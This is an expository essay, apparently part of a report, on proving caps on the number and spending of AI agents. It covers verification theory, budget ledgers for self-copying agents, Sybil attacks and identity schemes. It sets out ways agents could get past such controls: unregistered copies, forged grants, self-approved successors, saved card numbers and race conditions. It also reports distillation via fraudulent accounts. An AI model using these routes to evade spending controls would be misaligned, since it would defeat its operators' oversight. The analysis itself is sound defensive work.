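Whether a lossy counter machine always eventually halts, wherever it starts, thus becomes a question about an open system. No algorithm can answer this for every such machine, so none can verify every open system.

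This is less damaging to caps than it sounds, because the proof concerns something that must *eventually* happen, while a cap requires that something *never* happens. "Eventually" questions can be harder to decide. In *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols*, Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024) recall that for identical processes that communicate by broadcast, algorithms can decide the "never" questions but not all the "eventually" ones.

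Whether a cap holds also becomes undecidable once agents have identities and know their neighbours. In a proof that Esparza sketches, each process simulates one cell of a Turing machine's tape and exchanges messages with the cells on either side. The machine accepts its input exactly when a process in some long enough row can reach a particular state. Proving that no process can reach that state in a row of any length is therefore as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, also proves undecidability for anonymous processes that share counters and can test them for zero, although the problem becomes decidable again with a single counter or without the zero tests.

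Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents, which they model as a language model coupled to a computer. For a fixed number of agents with bounded memory, safety is decidable but, in the worst case, impractically hard to decide. If the number of agents has no limit, safety becomes undecidable again. They also show that agents can be safe alone but unsafe together. In their example, one agent only sends a number and the other does nothing harmful until it receives that number, so certifying each agent separately would miss the danger.

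### The decidable class can't express a useful cap on numbers

Kouvaros and colleagues find a class of open systems, which they call *collective*, that an algorithm can always decide. In a collective system, what happens to an agent may depend on which actions the others take, but not on whether any of them takes the same action as that agent. The robots on the track fit this description, but the trains don't, because an approaching train has to stay outside if another one approaches too.

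Kouvaros and colleagues note that mutual exclusion, the rule that only one agent at a time may do something, falls outside the class. A short argument shows the same for other caps on the number of agents in a state. Any agent in a collective system can be given a twin that joins just after it and copies its every action. The twin adds no new action, and the model records only which actions occur, not how many agents take them, so nothing changes for the original agent or any other. Therefore, if one agent can reach a state, any number can be in it at once, and the only cap of this kind that holds for every population is zero.

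### Mutual exclusion as a question about counts

The proof for the trains does not depend on which train is in the tunnel, so a *counting abstraction* can discard identities and keep only the number of agents in each state. It is usually written as a Petri net, a diagram in which each state is a place, each agent is a token, and transitions move tokens from place to place.

Checking the cap then means deciding whether the net can reach a situation with at least two tokens in the tunnel, which is a *coverability* question. More generally, a cap of *k* agents in a state fails exactly when *k* + 1 tokens can be in that state at once.

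The question is manageable because it asks about "at least" a given number. In a Petri net, extra tokens never block a move that was possible without them, so if one situation can lead to a breach, any larger one can too. Esparza describes an algorithm that uses this fact. It starts from the smallest bad situation, finds the smallest situations that lead there in one step, and repeats. Although there are infinitely many possible situations, the search always eventually finds nothing new.

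*Symbolic Model Checking using Intervals of Vectors* (2026) works through an example with two processes and a lock. The search starts with both processes in their protected sections and finishes after three rounds. The system is safe when both processes are outside those sections and there is one lock token, but not when there are two tokens.

*Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (Bozga, Iosif and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks connected in a particular shape, such as a chain or a star. In one example, a controller and its workers pass a token along a chain. In another, the controller is at the centre of a star. The method checks whether two workers can ever work at once. It represents an infinite family of networks with a finite set of Petri nets that can do everything the networks can, and possibly more. If none of the nets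 can put two tokens in the "work" place, which would represent two workers working at once, the cap holds for every network in the family. If one of them can, the cap may still hold, because the networks themselves may not be able to do the same.

Both the difficulty of the check and the kind of cap agents can keep depend on how the agents communicate. Esparza compares four mechanisms. Either broadcasts or locks can make a group of identical processes produce exactly one leader. Meetings between pairs of processes can't, and neither can shared memory without a lock, because whatever one process does, any number of others can do immediately afterwards. These weaker mechanisms allow checks in polynomial time when all the processes start in the same state. With locks, the memory needed can grow exponentially, and with broadcasts, the running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.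 So the populations that are easiest to check tend to be those in which no cap above zero could hold.

Guillou and colleagues found a useful exception in "wait-only" systems, where a process in any given state can either send messages or receive them, but not both. Any number of processes can be in a reachable sending state at once, but a waiting state may hold only one at a time. Without broadcasts, their method can calculate how many processes each waiting state can hold at once, and it can check a combination of such counts in polynomial time.

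### When a spending cap can hold for every number of agents

A total is simpler to analyse than the contents of a tunnel. Suppose each of *n* agents can add at least *e* to the total without passing a gate, whatever the other agents do, and that nobody can subtract from it. Together they can bring the total to at least *ne*, which exceeds a cap *C* when *n* is greater than *C*/*e*. Even if each payment agent may spend only 0.01 units, 10,001 of them can break the 100-unit cap, and that is a small number for software that can copy itself.

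Roupin's results include a formal counterpart. In a network of processes that raise and lower shared counters without testing whether they are zero, any counter that can rise above zero can rise arbitrarily high, because new processes can repeat the steps that raised it.

One way to cap the total for any number of agents is to give each new agent a smaller allowance. If the first agent may use 50 units, the second 25, the third 12.5 and so on, the total never exceeds 100. But somebody has to number the agents as they arrive and hold each to its own allowance, which in effect means checking every agent on entry.

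The other way is to have the gate approve spending before it happens, like the mediation point described earlier. For AI agents, the gate can be a software ledger. The proof has the same form as the one for the trains. The recorded total starts within the cap, and no approval can raise it above the cap. If every payment passes the gate, the agents have spent no more than the recorded total, whatever *n* is.

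The proof relies on the gate checking and recording each payment in one indivisible step. If two agents each ask for 60 units and the gate checks both requests before it records either, it approves both, and the total reaches 120. Esparza describes the same race in a shared memory without a lock, where two processes can both read that the memory is free and then both write to it. In Roupin's model, starting a counter at 1 instead of 0 is enough to prevent this race. Only one process can be the first to lower the counter, so the counter can single out one process among any number.

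### One train ignores the light

Now suppose train 3 runs different software and moves to *entering* whatever the light shows. If train 1 is in the tunnel and the light is red, train 3 enters anyway, and two trains are in the tunnel. The proof fails at its first step, which assumed that every train moves to *entering* only on green.

Even a train that follows every rule can then help break the cap. When train 1 exits, the light turns green, although train 3 is still inside. Train 2 then approaches, finds a green light and every other train waiting, and enters the tunnel behind train 3.

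A train that the light can't detect causes a different failure. It may obey the light and enter on green, but the light stays green behind it, so the second step of the proof fails and the next train follows it in, also on green. The undetected train corresponds to the hidden instance in the earlier sections.

This is consistent with the MCMAS-OP result, which is about trains that all follow one template. Kouvaros and colleagues say that their results extend to any finite number of templates, so an analyst could add "trains that ignore the light" as a second template and look for the breach. But the analyst would need to know in advance how the altered agents might behave.

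The model makes "stay outside on red" part of the train's own rules, so the mathematics is the same whether a driver obeys a signal or a steel barrier blocks the track. The difference matters only if someone changes the train, because a changed train could ignore a signal but a barrier would still stop it. A spending limit in an agent's own software works like the signal, while the bank's limit in the previous section works like the barrier.

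A weaker guarantee is still possible if some agents can get past the gate but their number is limited. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) divides agents into those a supervisor controls and those it doesn't, and lets both numbers change at every step. Its logic can express claims such as "at least *n* controllable agents can achieve this goal against at most *m* uncontrollable ones", and its algorithm checks them on finite models. In the paper's fortress example, a full garrison holds an entrance against any number of invaders, while a smaller one may hold it only against up to a certain number.

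If a tunnel has room for *K* trains and at most *m* trains might ignore the light, the light would have to allow no more than *K* − *m* of the other trains in the tunnel at once. It would also have to count only the exits of trains it had admitted. Otherwise, when a train that had ignored the light left, the system would wrongly count one of the *K* − *m* places as free. With a cap of one train and one train that might ignore the light, the light would have to stay red permanently.

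## Dividing one budget among all descendants of an agent

A gate that approves each payment in advance can keep total spending within its cap for any number of agents, and the proof is much the same as for the trains and their light. AI agents make this harder because they can copy themselves, rewrite their own code and go back to earlier versions. After each such change, somebody has to decide how much the new version may spend. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for these decisions.

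In the earlier example, an agent with a limit of 100 units has two successors that can spend 200 between them, because a rule that checks each successor separately allows both. Permissions can also combine badly. If one successor may read confidential data and the other may send messages to outsiders, together they can leak the data, although nobody authorised that.

### Registry, ledger and broker

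Zhu and Wang call each version of an agent a *generation*. Three components that the agents can't modify enforce the limits:

- The *generation registry* records every generation, its parent and a sequence number that no other generation in the population has had.
- The *population ledger* records which generations are active, what each may spend and what each has spent.
- The *broker* is the mediation point. It lets a payment through only if the ledger shows that the paying generation is active and has enough budget left.

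Two generations with identical files still have different numbers and separate budgets, so copying an agent's files does not copy its budget.

When an agent *forks*, the ledger divides the agent's remaining budget among its children. It checks that their budgets add up to no more than the parent had left, then deactivates the parent and activates the children in one indivisible step. If the parent had 80 units left, two children could receive 50 and 30, but not 80 each.

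A *replacement* has a single successor. The ledger first reserves the old version's remaining budget and blocks new payments from it. It then switches the old version off and the new one on in one step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to pay.

To *revoke* a lineage, the operator adds one ancestor to a list that the broker checks before every new payment. Each generation's record includes all its ancestors, so every descendant of that ancestor can no longer pay. The operator doesn't have to find those descendants, because even one that has been offline for a month will fail the check when it next tries to pay.

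A *rollback* restores old code as a new generation. Its budget is at most what its immediate predecessor had left. If version 1 started with 100 units and version 3 has 30 left, restoring version 1's code creates version 4 with at most 30 units.

### Why the total never exceeds the first grant

Let *B* be the original grant, *S* everything that the first agent and its descendants have spent, and *R* the sum of the remaining budgets of all active generations. *S* includes spending by generations that are no longer active. Zhu and Wang prove that *S* + *R* ≤ *B* after every step. In this example, *B* is 100:

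| Step | What happens | Spent (*S*) | Remaining active budgets | *S* + *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent A receives the grant | 0 | A 100 | 100 |
| 1 | A spends 20 | 20 | A 80 | 100 |
| 2 | A forks into B and C | 20 | B 50, C 30 | 100 |
| 3 | B spends 10 | 30 | B 40, C 30 | 100 |
| 4 | B forks into D and E, with 5 units left unassigned | 30 | C 30, D 25, E 10 | 95 |
| 5 | C rolls back to A's code and becomes F | 30 | D 25, E 10, F 30 | 95 |
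| 6 | The operator revokes B's lineage | 30 | F 30 | 60 |

The proof is by induction. The inequality is true at the start, when A has spent nothing and holds the whole grant. Suppose it is true before some later step:

1. A payment raises *S* and lowers *R* by the same amount, so the sum stays the same.
2. A fork or replacement removes the parent's remaining budget from *R* and adds no more than that amount back. The sum stays the same or falls. A rollback is a kind of replacement, so this covers it too.
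3. A revocation or shutdown removes budgets from *R* and leaves *S* alone, so the sum cannot rise.

The inequality is therefore true after every step. Since remaining budgets can't be negative, *S* never exceeds 100, however many descendants A has.

The proof also holds only if every transferred amount is non-negative, which software can easily fail to check. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that splits an agent's budget when the agent hands work to another agent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 units could give a child −50 and end up with 150. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

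More importantly, the theorem covers spending under only one grant. Once no generation in a population is active, an outside authority can issue a new grant, and spending under it starts again from zero. Zhu and Wang also give the population a permanent ceiling, but it applies to unspent budgets and doesn't count what earlier lineages spent. A population that spent 100 units in the morning and received a new grant of 100 at noon could spend 200 in a day without violating the theorem. To enforce a daily cap, whoever issues the grants must subtract what the population has already spent that day.

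### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 decisions, 14 to allow and 18 to deny, with the correct answers fixed beforehand. Twenty-four of the decisions concern changes to a single agent. They cover six parts of the agent, such as its code and its choice of model, and four kinds of change to each: harmless changes, changes to do less, changes to do more, and changes that weaken a control. The other eight decisions involve forks, replacements, revocations and similar events.

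The prototype decided all 32 correctly. Each decision went through two interfaces, one using direct calls and one using messages, for 64 replays. But both interfaces lead to the same ledger, so these are not 64 independent tests.

A separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 replays and rejected all 28 altered records. Zhu and Wang had changed a security-relevant fact in each altered record and recomputed the surrounding checksums, so that a checksum mismatch wouldn't reveal the change. In tests of the accounting, the successor of an agent that had spent 90 of 100 units could spend only 10. Zhu and Wang also stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement, and each time it recovered with exactly one version active.

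A rule that checks each successor separately would have decided 29 of the 32 cases correctly. It looks almost as good as the full protocol only because most of the cases involve a single agent. It would have missed one case in which siblings copied a budget and two that involved authority inherited through a lineage.

These results show that the prototype follows its rules in the chosen cases, but they don't measure how often it would fail against an agent trying to get around those rules. The prototype never lets two active generations hold the same permission, so it would need some change to run a fleet of identical payment agents. Zhu and Wang repeated the 32 decisions with real software from two public projects for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, but used only one descendant from each. In all the tests, they assumed that every payment reaches the broker.

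### Related proofs for trees of agents

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) prove similar limits for agents that remain active while delegating work, in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*. They require each agent's own use plus its children's budgets to fit within that agent's budget. They apply this rule separately to six quantities, including tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), tool calls and seconds.

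In the paper's example, a coordinator has 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens, and its three assistants have budgets totalling 100 calls and 160,000 tokens. The rule therefore leaves the coordinator no tool calls of its own. The software checks the whole plan and can reject an excessive one before any model runs. But the check only covers agents in the plan, and the proof assumes that each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget.

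L3M, a system from Amazon, goes further by proving properties of the code it runs. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) wrote both the program and the proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If a change to the program breaks a proved property, the program will not build.

In L3M, a parent lends its children part of its budget, measured in model calls. A proof checked in Lean shows that after one batch of loans, the children's limits plus the parent's available budget don't exceed the parent's limit. The proof doesn't yet cover later loans and returns, so the bound is unproven for a whole run.

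L3M also has a theorem that limits permissions throughout a tree of agents, but it doesn't cover permissions that a human grants later. The bound includes the permissions in the first agent's stored grant. Eisenach and colleagues had to add access to parents' own branches of the code repository, because a child also receives that access and the stored grant doesn't list it.

### Payments whose outcome is unknown

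A ledger can balance perfectly while the agents overspend, because messages about payments can arrive late or not at all. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments:

1. A coordinator allots one payment each to workers A and B, and B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply never reaches the coordinator.
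3. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back A's unused payment.
4. The coordinator gives that payment to B, which makes it.
5. A's original request finally goes through, which makes three payments.

A longer timeout would not solve the problem, because the coordinator still could not distinguish a failed payment from a successful one whose reply is delayed.

In Zhu and Wang's proposed remedy, the ledger reserves the largest possible charge before the request goes out. It releases the money only if the payment gateway proves that the payment did not happen and can no longer happen. If the outcome stays unknown, the money remains reserved or the operator writes it off. This protects the cap but can leave part of the budget unused.

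A network failure creates a similar problem when it separates two groups of agents. If one unit of the budget remains and both groups are allowed to spend it, they may spend it twice. While the connection is down, each group can safely spend only what the ledger assigned exclusively to it before the failure.

### Overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of AI agents running over budget in 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries document missing or broken budget controls and requests for new ones. The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software. It does not show how common they are, because Khan found the cases by searching public issue trackers for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop".

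A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the agent got stuck in a loop while condensing its conversation history. Developers released a fix two days after the report. In the agent framework Mastra, a component that uses a language model to observe an agent's work consumed up to 2 million tokens in a single call. A limit on the number of agents or calls would not have prevented this, and a budget check would have had to estimate how many tokens the call would use before allowing it.

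Eleven of the 110 entries involve agents that delegate work to several others. Khan reproduced the race described in the previous section, in which agents check a shared budget before any of them has recorded its spending. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. In each of the 30 trials, every agent spent 23 units, for a total of 69. The settings made the trials nearly identical, so the result shows that the race can cause overspending but is not an estimate of how often it does.

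In a corrected version, each agent had to reserve 31 units before its call, and only one agent at a time could make a reservation. The total never exceeded 60 in 30 trials. But two reservations would have totaled 62, so only one of the three agents could run, and 37 units went unspent.

### The ten assumptions

The conservation theorem for self-modifying agents depends on ten assumptions. The table shows how the payment system could fail without each one.

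| Assumption made by Zhu and Wang | How things could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the broker | A copy pays with a card number saved in its files. |
| Agents can't forge identities or records | An agent forges a new grant of 100 units. |
| The ledger never loses or reverses records | The firm restores yesterday's backup, and money already spent becomes available again. |
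| Records of descent are complete | An agent's record omits a revoked ancestor, so the agent can still pay. |
| The broker interprets and adds up requests correctly | It records a monthly charge of 8 units as a single payment of 8. |
| Each change to the ledger is indivisible | A crash leaves a parent and its children active together. |
| Approval of a new version comes from a party that the agent doesn't control | An agent approves its own successor through a second account. |
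| No transfer exceeds the parent's remaining budget, the original grant or the population's ceiling | A parent with 80 units left gives two children 60 each. |
| Every new payment requires a check for revoked ancestors | The broker accepts an approval that it saved before the revocation. |
| A repeated request counts as a retry only if it is identical to the original | An agent reuses the number of an approved 8-unit request to pay 50 units. |

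Most of these assumptions describe the firm's own ledger and broker, so the firm can test or try to prove them. The assumption about transfers is that the ledger checks the total at each one. The theorem adds that no sequence of payments, forks, rollbacks and revocations gets around that check, so it does more than restate the assumption. Preventing forgery and self-approval also depends on who controls the relevant keys and accounts. The prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request, so a real deployment would have to add this.

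Complete mediation is much harder to establish, because it requires that agents have no way to pay except through the broker. Inspecting the broker cannot show this, so the firm would also have to look for saved card numbers, suppliers that bill later, and employees who might pay on an agent's behalf. The theorem about lost messages does not cover agents that hold their own payment credentials, and L3M's confinement guarantees do not cover agents with unrestricted access to the computer's command line. A single exception can break the cap. If one copy has a card with 50 units on it, total spending can reach 150 while the ledger shows no more than 100.

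The protocol assumes complete records of descent only for generations that the ledger activates, so it still avoids needing a complete list of running copies. The ledger can enforce this assumption by refusing to activate any generation whose ancestry is missing. A copy started without the ledger has no record and no budget. If an active generation's ancestry is incomplete, revocation may fail, but total spending still stays within the grant as long as the ledger counts that generation's budget.

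### What happens to an unregistered copy

Suppose somebody copies the payment agent's files and starts the copy without registering it. If the bank accepts only payments that the broker has approved, the copy can't spend anything from the firm's account. The same is true of ten thousand such copies, so nobody has to estimate the number *h* of hidden copies.

A copy that also has the original agent's credentials can make payments, but they come out of the original's budget, so the total stays within the cap. A limit on the number of running copies would fail here, because the ledger would count the original and the copy as one generation. The next section covers the opposite problem, in which one party appears under many identities.

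This protection works because the owner of the resource enforces it, as the bank enforces its limit on each account in the earlier sections. Khan draws the same distinction for access to language models, saying that other code can bypass a spending limit in the customer's own program but not one that the provider enforces on its servers.

However, a provider can limit only the use of its own service. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, can cap spending within a session but cannot enforce a total across several providers. A firm that uses three providers and wants a combined cap of 100 units could divide it in advance, perhaps into 50, 30 and 20. As with the separated groups of agents, units left unused at one provider would then be unavailable at the others.

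The cap doesn't limit what an unregistered copy does elsewhere. The copy could spend money it had earned or stolen, run on a stranger's computer, or send messages through an account the firm doesn't control. None of this would appear in the ledger. The proof therefore establishes only that all copies together spend at most 100 units *from this account*. That may be all a firm needs to protect its money. A regulator trying to limit everything the copies do would need the owner of every relevant resource to demand authorisation and count use against a shared total.

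## When one party can hold many identities

Many resource owners already limit use, but usually per account. A payment service might let each account spend 8 units a day, hoping to keep each customer's total small. A customer with 13 accounts could still spend 104 units a day without exceeding any account's limit. If accounts are free, the limit doesn't bound what one customer can spend.

Security researchers call the use of many false identities by one party a *Sybil attack*. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under assumptions that no large system can realistically meet.

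### Why strangers can't prove that they are different

Douceur separates *entities*, the parties that take part, from *identities*, the names under which they appear. An identity can be a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge. Such a key shows that two messages came from the same holder, but two different keys may also belong to one holder.

In Douceur's model, all entities communicate through a shared network that delivers every message to everyone. The model deliberately rules out blocked or lost messages, so an attack that works in it doesn't depend on a faulty network. Honest entities present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can. The model leaves out direct cables between participants because a cable would identify whoever is at the other end.

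Without an authority, a participant can either test a new identity itself or rely on identities that it has already accepted. A test has to be something that two entities can do together but one can't do alone. For example, the tester could ask each identity to reply within a very short time, to store a large amount of random data, or to solve a puzzle that takes most of an ordinary computer's capacity. Douceur proves that such tests have two weaknesses:

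- **Unequal resources.** The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An entity with five times that participant's resources can therefore pass as five identities.
- **Different times.** If the tests don't all take place at once, one computer can pass them one after another. With a puzzle that takes an hour, an ordinary computer could open 24 accounts in a day and spend 192 units.

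Storage tests can partly avoid the timing problem, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails to produce them. But each participant must then devote most of its storage to the test for as long as it wants to remain a member.

Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers has similar problems. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five dishonest members can admit any number of invented newcomers, and fewer than five can do so if they have the resources to pass as five. Even honest members can be misled if they carry out their tests at different times. In a group of 100 honest members, one ordinary computer could present a different identity to each of 20 groups of five. Five members would vouch for each identity, so the whole group would accept all 20, and together they could spend 160 units.

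To rule out one party holding many identities, the participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would all have to test every identity at the same time. If they also accepted vouchers, each identity would need more of them than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. Equal resources are an especially poor assumption for AI, since one participant may have a laptop and another a data centre.

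The result on unequal resources is useful for a cap only if someone knows how many times more resources the strongest participant has than the weakest. If that figure is at most five and all the tests take place at once, no party can get more than five accounts or spend more than 40 units.

Douceur also points out that systems with no apparent authority often depend on one. The storage system CFS identified each machine partly by its internet address, so it relied on the organisations that allocate addresses. An unrelated plan to add a privacy feature to internet addresses threatened to weaken that protection. A payment service's limit of one account per phone number similarly depends on how easily customers can get more numbers.

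### Which caps are vulnerable

Extra accounts don't help anyone exceed a total that one ledger enforces for everybody, such as the budget ledger in the previous section, because a thousand accounts would still draw on the same 100 units. The Sybil attack works against limits on each account, and against any rule that counts each account as a separate party.

Reputation systems for agents have the same weakness that Douceur found in vouching. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that checks a stranger's standing in a shared reputation pool before doing business. The scores come from other agents' reports, so the agents in the pool can work together to raise or lower them. Reid and colleagues present this case as hypothetical, but the first such systems are already under development.

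### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security company Wiz then found that anyone could read the site's database. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The site did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, so a short program could have registered millions.

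Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million users, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. If the 1.5 million registered agents included all of those, one person accounted for two-thirds of them, and the rest averaged about 29 per owner.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that only 184,909 agents, about 12 percent of those registered, posted or commented between the site's launch and 6 October. The number active in a single week peaked at around 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that.

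Even this lower figure isn't a reliable count of AI agents. It leaves out agents that only read and voted, and it includes people, because Wiz found that humans could post as agents by sending the site a simple request. The 17,000 owners are also a count of accounts, and one person may have had several.

Behaviour can reveal some connections that registration hides. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments in a two-week sample, with timing coordinated to within a second. After the site intervened, such activity fell to 0.5 percent. Li also used timing to look for human involvement. The software behind most of the agents activates them on a regular schedule, so erratic gaps between posts suggest that a person is prompting them. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8 percent had erratic timing and 15.3 percent had regular timing.

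These methods work best when operators aren't trying to avoid them. An operator could add random delays to make one program look like several people, or run a thousand agents on slightly different schedules. Requiring a test before each post doesn't solve the problem either, because one party can pass the tests for many accounts, one after another. Moltbook, for example, requires agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle normally used to tell humans from software, before they can post, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026).

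### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

A few operators hid heavy use of Anthropic's Claude models behind large numbers of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

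That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account could have left the whole operation intact if the traffic had been spread evenly. The traffic was uneven, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged thousands of exchanges each. But a developer that reached such a limit could have opened more accounts.

In a later, larger case, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. The accusation was made in a letter dated 10 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Each account would have averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which would not look unusual for a single customer.

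None of these exchanges was hidden in the sense used so far, because they all went through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, which could count them. Anthropic had difficulty working out which accounts had the same operator. It linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, and identified the developers partly from information attached to their requests. Moonshot's mixture of account types made its campaign harder to recognise.

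Resellers complicate the count further. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access through commercial services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Counting such a network as a single customer would attribute other people's use to one developer, while counting each account separately would miss the developer's total. The published figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic found.

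Moltbook's registrations made the population look much larger than it was, so a regulator could have wrongly concluded that a cap of one million agents had been broken. The accounts at Anthropic made each operator's use look much smaller than it was, so a regulator could have missed violations of a cap on each customer.

### Binding agents to verified people and firms

One response is to create the authority that Douceur's model lacks. He, Shan and colleagues describe a national system in China in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). It links agents to verified people or firms without revealing their names to the services the agents use. When they wrote, the system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from its use. They helped build it or work for institutions involved in it, and He, the first author, has a financial interest in the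 venture that operates it.

For an individual, the process has three steps:

1. The person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check. The ministry gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number for that person but no name.
2. The person installs the Center's connector, a piece of software that runs alongside the agent, and registers the agent's public key. The Center issues a credential that links the key to the person's pseudonymous identifier.
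3. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.

Firms follow a similar process, but a body that manages company registrations verifies them instead of the ministry. For individuals, the system divides the information as follows:

| Who | What they hold | What they don't hold |
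|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The link from the reference number to the person's name | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The link from the reference number to the person's agents | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agents' public addresses | Either half of the link |
| A service that the agent calls | The agent's identifier and a record of its calls | The person's name or reference number |

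To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. The separation rests on law and organisation, not on cryptography, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone in the system.

Whether this helps with a cap depends on who does the counting and whether they count per agent or per person. One verified person can link any number of agents without another identity check. If a shop allows 8 units per agent, a person with 100 agents can spend 800. The shop can't tell that the agents belong together, but the State Information Center can, because they all share a reference number. A limit of 8 units per person would require the Center, or somebody with equivalent information, to add up the spending.

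The same secrecy makes bans difficult. A service can block an agent, but the agent's owner can link a new one and return. The State Information Center can revoke the credentials of all of a person's agents, and services that check credentials will then refuse those agents' next calls. The Center is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it.

An agent can start sub-agents, which can inherit its identity. If they share the parent's connector, they also use its key, so nobody can tell from a signature which agent in the group acted. As with the copied credentials in the previous section, a spending cap on the key would still work, but a cap on the number of copies would not. He and colleagues acknowledge that their system can trace an action only to the whole group. A sub-agent with its own connector needs a separate link.

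Someone who wants more accounts can also get around identity verification by paying or coercing other people to register, or by stealing their identities. Every system of real-name registration has produced a black market of this kind, according to He and colleagues, so they expect one here too. Under a limit of 8 units per person, a party that recruits 12 others could spend 104 units. Identity checks make each additional 8 units harder to get, but they don't set a firm limit on what one party can obtain.

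Registering an agent is voluntary under current law, and services that don't need accountability may accept calls without proof. According to He and colleagues, the connector ensures that no agent can bypass the identity layer, but it can do this only where a service demands the credential. Elsewhere, an unregistered agent can still run, send messages, make purchases and start further copies. A copy that gained access to a registered agent's connector could presumably also pass as one of that agent's sub-agents.

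A separate set of Chinese standards covers how agents find and work with one another. Lin and Zhang (2026) reported in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that more than 2,000 agents received identity codes at a conference on the standards. The standards are meant to cut costs and improve security so that more firms adopt agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Those goals don't require every agent to have a code, and the number of codes doesn't indicate how many agents are running.

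The problem is greater on the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that no central body there has the standing to require identities. Agents join identity schemes voluntarily, which leaves coverage "incomplete by construction".

### Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins

The other response is to give participants influence in proportion to some scarce resource, rather than counting them. Bitcoin, a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments, does this with computing power. Its rules allow no more than 21 million coins, even though anyone can take part without registering and nobody has a complete list of participants.

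Computers called *miners* gather payments into blocks and compete to add them to the record. To add a block, a miner must find a number that gives a sufficiently small result when hashed together with the block's contents. The hash function's output is unpredictable, so miners have to guess, but anyone can check a solution almost instantly. Douceur describes a very similar puzzle as a way of testing identities.

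Bitcoin uses the puzzle differently, because it can work without anyone checking whether two miners are distinct. Every guess has the same chance of success, so a miner who makes 10 percent of all the guesses will find about 10 percent of the blocks, whether it uses one name or a thousand. Since each guess applies to one particular block, a miner can't reuse the same work under another name. A miner with more computers still has more influence, as Douceur's first result would predict.

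The miner who adds a block may create a certain number of new coins. This allowance began at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years, so the total is:

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21,000,000

The true maximum is very slightly lower, because the software rounds each allowance down to the nearest hundred-millionth of a coin. More computing power speeds up the creation of coins only briefly, because the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes.

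Miners don't enforce the limit alone. Any user can run a *full node*, a program that checks the entire record independently. For each block, it checks that:

- the solution to the puzzle is correct and the block continues a valid chain of earlier blocks;
- every payment carries a valid authorisation and spends coins that exist and that nobody has already spent;
- no payment gives out more coins than it takes in;
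- the miner's reward is no more than the current allowance plus the fees from the payments in the block.

Since block 840,000, in 2024, the allowance has been 3.125 coins. If the fees in a block come to 0.1 coins, the miner may take at most 3.225. Full nodes will reject the block if it awards its miner 4 coins, however much computing power went into it. A node can therefore enforce the limit without knowing how many miners or other nodes exist.

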